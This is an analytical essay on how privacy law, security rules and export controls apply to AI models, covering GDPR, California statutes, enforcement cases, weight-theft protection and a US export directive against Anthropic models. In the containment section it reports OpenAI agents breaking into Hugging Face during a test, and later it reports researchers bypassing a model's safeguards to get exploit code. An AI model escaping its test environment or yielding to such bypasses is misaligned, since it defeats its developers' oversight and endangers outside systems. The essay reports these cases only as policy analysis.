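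The Board did not put a number on "insignificant", and national regulators decide case by case. They may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documents, such as records of how it filtered its sources and how the model performed against known attacks. A successful test is evidence only about the attacks it covered. Since a model fails if it exposes even one person's data, it is hard to see how a model trained on much of the web could pass. Developers still have a strong reason to try, because the Board considers that the GDPR would not apply to running a truly anonymous model, even if its developer had trained it unlawfully.

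The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) amended the state's privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". These include compressed and encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, dismisses the Hamburg paper in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, where she calls it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data.

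Bauer-Kahan's bill is less clear on this point than she is. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* records that an earlier draft named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The final text refers to AI systems but does not define them, and the industry group CCIA (2024) objected to the missing definition when it asked for a veto. A legislative analysis cited by Francis and colleagues suggests that companies could meet deletion requests by filtering outputs, so legislators may have cared more about what a system produces than about what its weights contain.

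The California act also exempts publicly available information, including anything a company reasonably believes that a person or the media has lawfully made public. The final text omits the earlier draft's exclusion of data scraped from websites from this exemption. Much of a typical training set may therefore fall outside the law, regardless of what the model's weights contain.

### When the answer depends on the holder

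In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice complicated the European position in a case unrelated to AI. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to the names. The SRB then passed comments to an outside firm.

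The Court held in *EDPS v SRB* that personal opinions always relate to the people who express them, but that coded data is not always personal data for the recipient. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) describes this as clarifying the relative nature of personal data. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about the transfer, because that duty applied when it collected their comments. The case arose under the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically.

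If the same reasoning applies to models, the same weights can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. A developer that still has the training data can look up a name and then test what the model retains about that person. A factory that uses a copy of the model to draft maintenance manuals has no such data and no reason to look. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* similarly treats the prompt as the key to the few personal details a model has memorised, and considers whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key in each application. The EDPB has since moved in this direction. In its draft guidelines of July 2026, it accepts that the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

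In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a relative test into the GDPR itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the change because the test depends on whether the particular organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that a definition should state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports.

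The member states sided with the critics. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's October 2026 position keeps the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations could not start until the Parliament settled its own position, and the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments to the privacy parts of the package in its *Ranking*. The GDPR changes were still only planned in mid-November, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. But rejecting the Commission's wording would not undo *EDPS v SRB*, because the Court was interpreting the definition that the Council wants to keep.

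### A false birthday

Suppose a chatbot gives a real teacher's birthday as 4 May when she was born in November. The wrong date is still personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. A right to correction would make little sense if only accurate information counted. The Hamburg Commissioner considers a similar case and accepts that the person can demand access, correction and sometimes erasure from the organisation running the chatbot, but only for the inputs and outputs.

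Whether the error is in the weights depends on how it arose. The model may have memorised a wrong birthday that appeared on enough web pages, or it may have had no date for the teacher and produced a plausible one. Asking the same question 100 times in fresh conversations helps distinguish the two, because a memorised date will recur while an invented one will usually vary. The EDPB gives little weight to this difference. It accepts that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. It also tells regulators to check that outputs do not relate to people in the training data, and even an invented birthday would fail that check if the teacher appeared there.

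Under California's law, a person's true birthday may be exempt because it is in public records. A birthday invented by a model is in no record, so the law, read literally, could cover the false date but not the true one.

The teacher wants the chatbot to stop giving the wrong date, and both the Hamburg and EDPB approaches give her rights over the output, so the dispute about weights matters less to her. The company can block the answer or have the chatbot look up the date in a reliable source.

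### An address in open weights

The weights matter much more once a developer has published them. Suppose a model that anyone can download gives a woman's correct address once in every 1,000 attempts when a user enters her name. After 3,000 attempts, the chance that the address has appeared at least once is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

A program can make these attempts quickly and cheaply. But a stranger may not be able to tell which three or so of the 3,000 answers are right. A former partner who knows what town she moved to can quickly discard most of the wrong ones.

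The Hamburg paper's reasoning about effort fits a hosted chatbot better than a downloaded model, which has no filters unless the user adds them and no operator to notice someone asking the same question 3,000 times. The model would very probably not be anonymous under the EDPB's test, because regulators must consider direct access to the model and the Board warns that an unknown number of people may try unknown methods on a public one.

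*EDPS v SRB* could help a company that downloaded the model for some other purpose and cannot realistically identify the woman, but it helps the developer less. Francis and colleagues describe the lawyer David Rosenthal's argument that anyone who passes on information is disclosing personal data if the recipient can identify the person. In California, model weights alone may not count as an AI "system", though a chatbot built on them would.

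A ruling in the woman's favour would achieve little in practice. The developer could leave her address out of the next version, but it could not recall the copies people already had.

### Removing a person from the weights

A database operator can erase a person by deleting a row, but training a model spreads information about that person across many weights, each of which also affects unrelated answers. The surest way to remove the information is to delete the person's data and retrain the model from scratch. At the chip prices used earlier to estimate the cost of California's threshold, retraining a model like Llama 3.1 405B would require about $53 million in computing alone. No developer will do that for each request, although it can save up requests for its next model. The developer would also have to find every page about the person without deleting pages about others with the same name.

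Unlearning methods aim for the same effect at a fraction of the cost. Typically, the developer trains the finished model a little further, penalising it for producing the unwanted text and rewarding it for performing as before on everything else. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods and found that the models still retained 21% of the unwanted material on average. Rounding the weights to 4-bit numbers, a routine way to make a model smaller, raised the figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding largely reversed it. Much of the material was therefore still in the models but hidden, and anyone who downloads a model can round its weights.

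Output filters are quick to apply, and OpenAI lets people ask for their data to be removed from ChatGPT's answers. But Francis and colleagues note that the company has to keep a person's details to recognise and block them. A filter also doesn't protect the data from someone who has the weights. The EDPB accepts that such measures can make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but notes that they may not reduce the risk of direct extraction. A filter is therefore probably enough if only outputs can contain personal data, as in the Hamburg paper, but not if the weights contain it too. Companies may also be unable to use the difficulty of erasure as a defence, since an EDPB task force concluded in 2024 that "technical impossibility" cannot justify breaking the GDPR.

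Developers can do more before training, by removing duplicate pages and personal details. They can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to hide its remaining influence. Google did this with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, and found no detectable memorisation in the 50-token test. The guarantee covers single passages, so the model could still learn a detail that appeared in many of them. Training this way also made the model much less capable, and it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

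## When training on personal data is lawful, and the penalties when it is not

The web pages used to train AI models are full of personal data. Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal ground to collect and use that data, whether or not the model's weights contain any of it. The law offers six grounds, including consent and a contract with the person. For text scraped from the web, developers usually rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which lets a company use people's data without their consent unless their interests and rights outweigh the company's reasons for using it.

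Consent would rarely work as an alternative, according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026). A scraper has no relationship with the people whose pages it copies and usually cannot identify them all. In the EDPB's view, people do not consent to training by posting publicly, even if the website does nothing to block scrapers.

### The test step by step

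To rely on legitimate interest, a developer must have a legitimate aim, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh that aim.

The aim must be lawful, clearly stated and real. A commercial aim qualifies. When a German court examined Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts, it accepted Meta's economic interest in developing and selling an AI product (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The developer of a general-purpose model may not know what customers will do with it, which should make the aim harder to state clearly, but the EDPB only recommends that the developer describe the project's objective, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. Almost any developer can do that, so this step excludes very little.

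The necessity test restricts developers more. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if the developer could achieve the same aim with a model that uses none. A strict reading might rule out training on the open web, but a language model trained without biographies or news reports would be much less useful. The EDPB accepts that developers may use very large volumes of data, but wants them to define in advance what they will collect, filter out bank and location data they do not need, and consider using artificial text instead. Artificial text only partly avoids the problem, because the models that generate it were themselves trained on scraped pages.

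Most disputes are about the balancing step. Regulators look at how private the data is, how many people it concerns, whether they include children, what could happen to them, and whether they could reasonably have expected this use. The EDPB gives two examples of someone posting on a content-sharing site:

- The site is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells users that it may happen. The user can reasonably expect AI developers to take the post.
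- The site forbids AI training, blocks bots with a CAPTCHA and uses robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away. The user cannot reasonably expect it.

A person's protection therefore depends partly on settings someone else chose. The reasoning is also less helpful when someone else wrote the post. A mother who describes her son's illness on an open forum may expect strangers to read her post, but her son may not know it exists.

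### Filters, notices and opt-outs

A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests leaving out pages behind a login, replacing names with placeholders, removing duplicates to reduce memorisation, and publishing a list of the sites scraped. Only measures that go beyond the developer's existing legal duties count, and the EDPB appears to be expanding those duties. Its 2024 opinion listed respect for robots.txt as a possible extra safeguard, but the 2026 draft puts it under data minimisation, which is compulsory.

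In the EDPB's examples, a company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, and does nothing to prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and names its sources. Few large web crawls meet the conditions for text models, because so much of the information online about people was posted by others.

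Opt-outs are the safeguard people can use themselves. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, anyone may object, for reasons relating to their own situation, when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interest. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. As an extra safeguard, it can accept objections without asking for a reason and wait between collecting the data and training on it, so that people can object before training makes deletion much harder.

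People can object to scraping only if they know about it. The GDPR normally requires a company to tell people that it has obtained their data from elsewhere, unless this would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB would apply this exception to a developer that collects 20 years of posts from people it has no means of contacting, and let it publish a notice on its website instead. It would not apply the exception to a developer that collects data on a closed group of 5,000 people and has their names and email addresses. Most people in a web crawl are much closer to the first case, so they will learn about the scraping only if they happen to visit the developer's website.

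### Health, politics and other sensitive data

Passing the whole legitimate interest test may still not be enough to make training lawful. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Any large crawl of the web will contain such data.

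The EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines. The EU Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applied to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The engine did not have to check every page in advance, but it had to act when a person complained about a result. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could protect a developer that collects sensitive data unintentionally and cannot reliably detect it beforehand. The developer would have to filter its sources, delete sensitive data as soon as it found any, test whether users could extract it from the model, and monitor the outputs.

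The comparison helps developers but is not very close. A search engine can remove a link and leave the rest of its index intact, while a developer has no reliable way to remove one fact from a model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting this limit but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements accordingly. If the courts reject the comparison, a developer could be breaking the law even with a legitimate interest and excellent safeguards. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

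### Does legitimate interest stretch to the whole web?

Privacy advocates argue that a company's legitimate interests do not justify training AI on personal data. Max Schrems, founder of noyb, warns in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game". Someone who joined a forum in 2006 could not have expected a company that did not yet exist to train a chatbot on her posts. A 2023 EU Court of Justice judgment against Meta gives this view some support. The court did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' rights, given the scale of Meta's data use and that users could not reasonably expect it.

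Developers correctly reply that nobody could obtain consent from everyone who appears on the web. A consent rule would therefore end most training on web text, but that does not make the training lawful. Developers still have to argue that the benefits of their models outweigh people's interests. The reply also doesn't work for a company that trains on its own users' posts. Meta could ask every Instagram user for consent, though many would presumably refuse or ignore the request.

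Developers have the strongest case for relying on legitimate interest when they train on ordinary public pages that people posted themselves, any one page has little effect on the model, and they have taken precautions against memorisation. The case is much weaker for children's data and for anything people shared with a limited audience.

EU legislators may settle part of the dispute. Under the member states' October 2026 position on the Digital Omnibus, a new Article 88bis of the GDPR would state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many developers already do this and that the article would put a contested practice into law. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the article "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail. However, Cornelißen describes the text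 as referring back to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. If the final text keeps that test, the amendment would confirm that AI training can qualify, but a particular developer could still fail the test. noyb has a stronger argument that the safeguards named in the article, such as the right to object, would apply even without it. The Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027.

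### Italy and OpenAI

The Italian privacy regulator, the Garante, acted first, ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. Ten days earlier, a breach had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer notices, an objection form and an age check.

After further investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign.

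The Court of Rome annulled both on 18 March 2026, but did not decide whether the training was lawful. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time of the breach, so any national regulator could act against it. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases. According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court concluded that the Garante had lost its jurisdiction to Ireland's regulator.

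Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up Europe's record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", though in 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for lacking a legal basis. OpenAI's case was the one most likely to produce a ruling on how a leading developer trains its models, but it did not produce one.

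### Meta in Ireland, Brazil and Germany

In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, asked it to. The privacy group noyb had filed complaints about the plan in 11 countries.

Brazil's regulator went further the next month and ordered Meta to stop or be fined 50,000 reais a day. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its opt-out form and temporarily exclude the accounts of under-18s.

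Meta tried again in Europe in 2025 and told users how to object. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May, four days before training was due to begin. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling*, the court reasoned that Meta met each step of the test: its purpose was legitimate, it needed large volumes of data, and its interests outweighed those of users once the court took its safeguards into account.

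The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the court's decision to side with Meta convincing, but the ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* expects criticism of the decision because the posts might include sensitive data and information about minors. Meta used only adults' accounts, but adults post a lot about their children.

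### X and private messages

The DPC was tougher on X, whose posts xAI used to train its Grok models. In August 2024 the DPC went to Ireland's High Court, the first time it had used this power. The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X* reports that X then agreed to permanently stop using the data. The undertaking covered only public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so it did not settle whether X could train on others. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into Grok's training on public posts by European users.

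AI agents have since created a new source of training data. An agent that manages someone's email can read messages from people who have never used it. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that X suspended training on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about people other than the user. X did so in November 2026, after the DPC raised concerns.

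The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, reports that several companies other than X had planned to train models on private messages collected through agents or similar tools. The DPC told them that this breaches the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. This is the clearest limit a European regulator has put on training data, and it follows easily from the balancing test, since a person writing to a friend has no reason to expect the friend's software to pass the message to an AI developer. But it depends on promises from companies the DPC did not name, so outsiders cannot check whether they are kept.

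### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Two countries treated the Chinese developer DeepSeek differently, largely because it responded to them differently. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data DeepSeek had collected and used for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores.

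In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated, suspending new downloads in February 2025 while the privacy regulator investigated. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent and had given them no way to keep prompts out of training. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, added an opt-out and resumed downloads in late April.

Neither regulator could do much about the model itself, because DeepSeek had already published the weights.

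### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so a developer there does not need a legal ground for each use of personal data. Federal laws protect some kinds of personal data, such as medical records and data that online services collect from young children. State privacy acts add broader rights, though California's act largely exempts public information.

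California relies more on disclosure. Under AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians must publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed any, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Residents cannot tell from this whether a dataset contains their own personal information. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, has no compute threshold, and does not restrict what data developers may use. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

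China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to obtain consent before training on personal information, unless another law provides an exception. The Personal Information Protection Law does not recognize a company's legitimate interests as a general basis for using personal data. It does let companies use information that is already public within a "reasonable" scope, unless the person refuses or the use would significantly affect them. The Chinese and European rules may therefore lead to similar results for scraped web pages. They differ more for data from a company's own users, because a Chinese company cannot rely on its commercial interests in place of consent. Fines for serious violations can reach 5% of annual revenue.

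### From a new notice to a deleted model

The mildest remedy requires a company to change its notices or add an opt-out, as DeepSeek did in South Korea. This costs the company little and does not change the model.

GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025). OpenAI complained that its €15 million fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period. But the fine was less than a third of the roughly $53 million it would cost to retrain a model like Llama 3.1 405B, so a developer might reasonably prefer paying the fine to retraining.

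A halt to processing is harder for a developer to absorb. Meta, for example, began training on European posts about a year later than planned. But a developer can keep training on other data during a halt, and the halt does not affect models it has already finished.

Deletion is the most severe remedy. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, regulators can order a developer to erase the unlawful part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, so regulators have to consider how serious the violation was, how much data it involved, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

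The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already required companies to destroy models. It has no general privacy statute to enforce, but can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts, but kept them and used some to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms built with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar condition in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

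These were specialised systems that few other companies depended on. Deleting a general-purpose model would disable every product built on it, including those of innocent companies. The FTC's legal theory also fits scraping poorly, because it relied on Everalbum breaking a promise to its customers, and a developer that copies a stranger's blog has usually made the blogger no promise. The theory works better against a company that trains on users' data after telling them it won't, or that quietly changes its terms. The FTC warned companies about such changes in 2024.

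### Using a model after unlawful training

A regulator may find that a developer had no legal ground for its training data but not order it to delete the model. In the EDPB's view, whether the model can still be used then depends on whether it still contains personal data and on who is using it.

If a model was trained unlawfully on personal data but contains none, the breach does not affect the model's later use. If the model does contain personal data and its original developer wants to keep running it, regulators decide case by case whether the breach affects the lawfulness of that use. A developer that again relies on legitimate interest must count the unlawful training against itself when it balances its interests with people's rights.

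A company that obtains the model from the developer has to make its own checks. For example, the EDPB expects a recruitment firm that builds a tool for sorting applications to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. The firm should check more thoroughly if its use of the model could do more harm to the people in that data. It could not ignore a published ruling against the developer, but without one it will have little evidence beyond the developer's own account. National law may be stricter. The EDPB notes that, under Italy's privacy code, nobody may use personal data that was processed unlawfully.

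Critics can fairly object that the EDPB's approach lets a developer break the law, make the model anonymous and keep the benefit. The approach is defensible if privacy law is meant to protect the people in the data, because a model that reveals nothing about them does them no further harm. The FTC's orders instead follow the principle that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. Everalbum had to delete its models whether or not anyone could recover a photograph from them.

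## What "security" means in these laws

A regulator can order a developer to delete a model, but the order does nothing about a copy that somebody has already stolen. Many security rules exist to prevent that theft. Officials also use the word "security" for other aims, so two governments can both claim to regulate AI security and require quite different things. The word has four main meanings:

- **Weight protection:** the developer stops thieves from copying the weights.
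- **Containment:** the developer stops a model from getting out of its test environment.
- **Denial:** a government keeps dangerous capabilities from hostile states and criminals by limiting who may use a model.
- **Content control:** in China, a company keeps its model's outputs within the state's limits on speech.

### Protecting weights from theft

A thief who takes a model's weights avoids almost all the cost of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also use the model without being monitored.

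RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the type of attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attack it should probably withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
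| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups making little effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime and insider attacks | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states at full effort |

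Each level adds to the measures of the level below. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers. At SL3, even authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the developer isolates the storage and adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

The speed limit works because weights are enormous and answers are small. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. If the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying the weights takes

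8.1 × 10^11 ÷ 10^6 = 8.1 × 10^5 seconds,

or more than nine days, during which somebody may notice. The same connection can carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, enough for several thousand users at once.

The evidence for the higher levels is weaker. RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do, because states keep their best methods secret. RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres.

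### What the EU and California require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for the hardware that holds it. The Code of Practice makes this more specific. A developer that signs it must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and outside groups without state backing, and choose measures that match what its model can do. The Code lists measures, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, but a developer may use others that achieve the same objective.

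California requires less. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, and then do what it has described, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

A developer that protects its best model to SL2 and honestly says so complies with SB 53 as long as it keeps to its description, but it probably breaks the Code, because SL2 does not cover insiders. California's approach has some value because customers and journalists can compare what developers publish, and a developer that does less than it promises is breaking the law. But it also encourages developers to make vague promises, because those are the easiest to keep.

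SB 53's clause covers only weights, although a rival could gain as much from a developer's training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five levels to these methods and notes that an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. Limiting how fast data can leave a server doesn't prevent this. SB 53's omission of training methods matters more as developers' progress comes more from better methods and less from larger training runs.

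### Keeping a model in its test environment

Containment seems similar to weight protection, except that the threat comes from inside the system. The Code of Practice partly treats it this way, counting a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat. Restricted interfaces and speed limits help against both human and software insiders.

Protections against weight theft help much less when an agent leaves its weights where they are and acts over the internet, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A connection so slow that copying the weights would take nine days can still carry a few kilobytes of attack commands in a fraction of a second. A developer can therefore have excellent protection against theft but poor containment. SB 53 treats models that evade their developer's control mostly as a catastrophic risk, separately from its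 clause on weights.

### When a developer publishes the weights

RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model is pointless once the model is publicly available. SB 53 likewise covers only unreleased weights, and the Code's security commitment ends when a developer makes the weights available for download. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

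A developer may break its security duties by letting one spy copy a model's weights, but not by giving the same weights to everyone. This makes sense for a harmless model, since the public loses nothing when somebody steals what the developer was going to give away. For a dangerous model, the decision to publish matters far more than the security of the server. Security rules don't cover that decision, so only risk rules can restrain it.

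Publishing a model also makes it harder for a government to keep it from adversaries. US export rules generally exclude published software, and anyone, including an adversary's intelligence service, can download a free model.

### The US tries to control exports

The United States first tried to keep advanced models from adversaries by controlling exports of the models' weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required companies to get a licence before exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would also have capped chip exports country by country.

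The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the government had given up its only export control written for model weights.

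Thirteen months later it imposed a much broader restriction on a single company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

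After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" (News Times, 2026, republishing Bloomberg). Anthropic needed the licence to export, re-export or transfer either model. The letter also covered "deemed exports", in which a company releases technology to a foreigner inside the United States, and in it Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

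The order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. People often describe it as a ban on non-citizens, but it exempted lawful residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

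### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation does not easily justify an order that also covered Canadian lawyers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

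Both powers also apply only to exports. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power.

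The department's best argument is that a foreign company with access could copy some of a model's capability by distillation if it asked enough questions. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing as law. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The argument is better as policy, but it supports limiting how many questions a customer may ask, not testing the customer's nationality. A nationality test would block users such as a nurse in Toronto without catching a distillation operation run through American accounts.

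The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could instead count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. That might cover instructions for making a weapon part. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Three days later, Lutnick let "trusted partners" named in an annex, and their foreign staff, use Mythos. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. This made the lawsuit much less urgent.

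### What the directive achieved

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. Anthropic tested other models, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, a Chinese company already offered everything the order denied to China.

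Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and to tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards. These promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them after the government had shown it could shut down a product overnight.

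The larger effect was on how companies release models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to initially limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. The government has thus obtained a form of denial through negotiation, without a statute that defines which capabilities are too dangerous to share or who counts as trusted.

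### The request to pause cryptography research

Denial can also apply to knowledge. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that company researchers had found with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

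Other results stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. According to the article, the administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China would steal the work. The article does not describe the request as a legal order. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed accounts of such a request.

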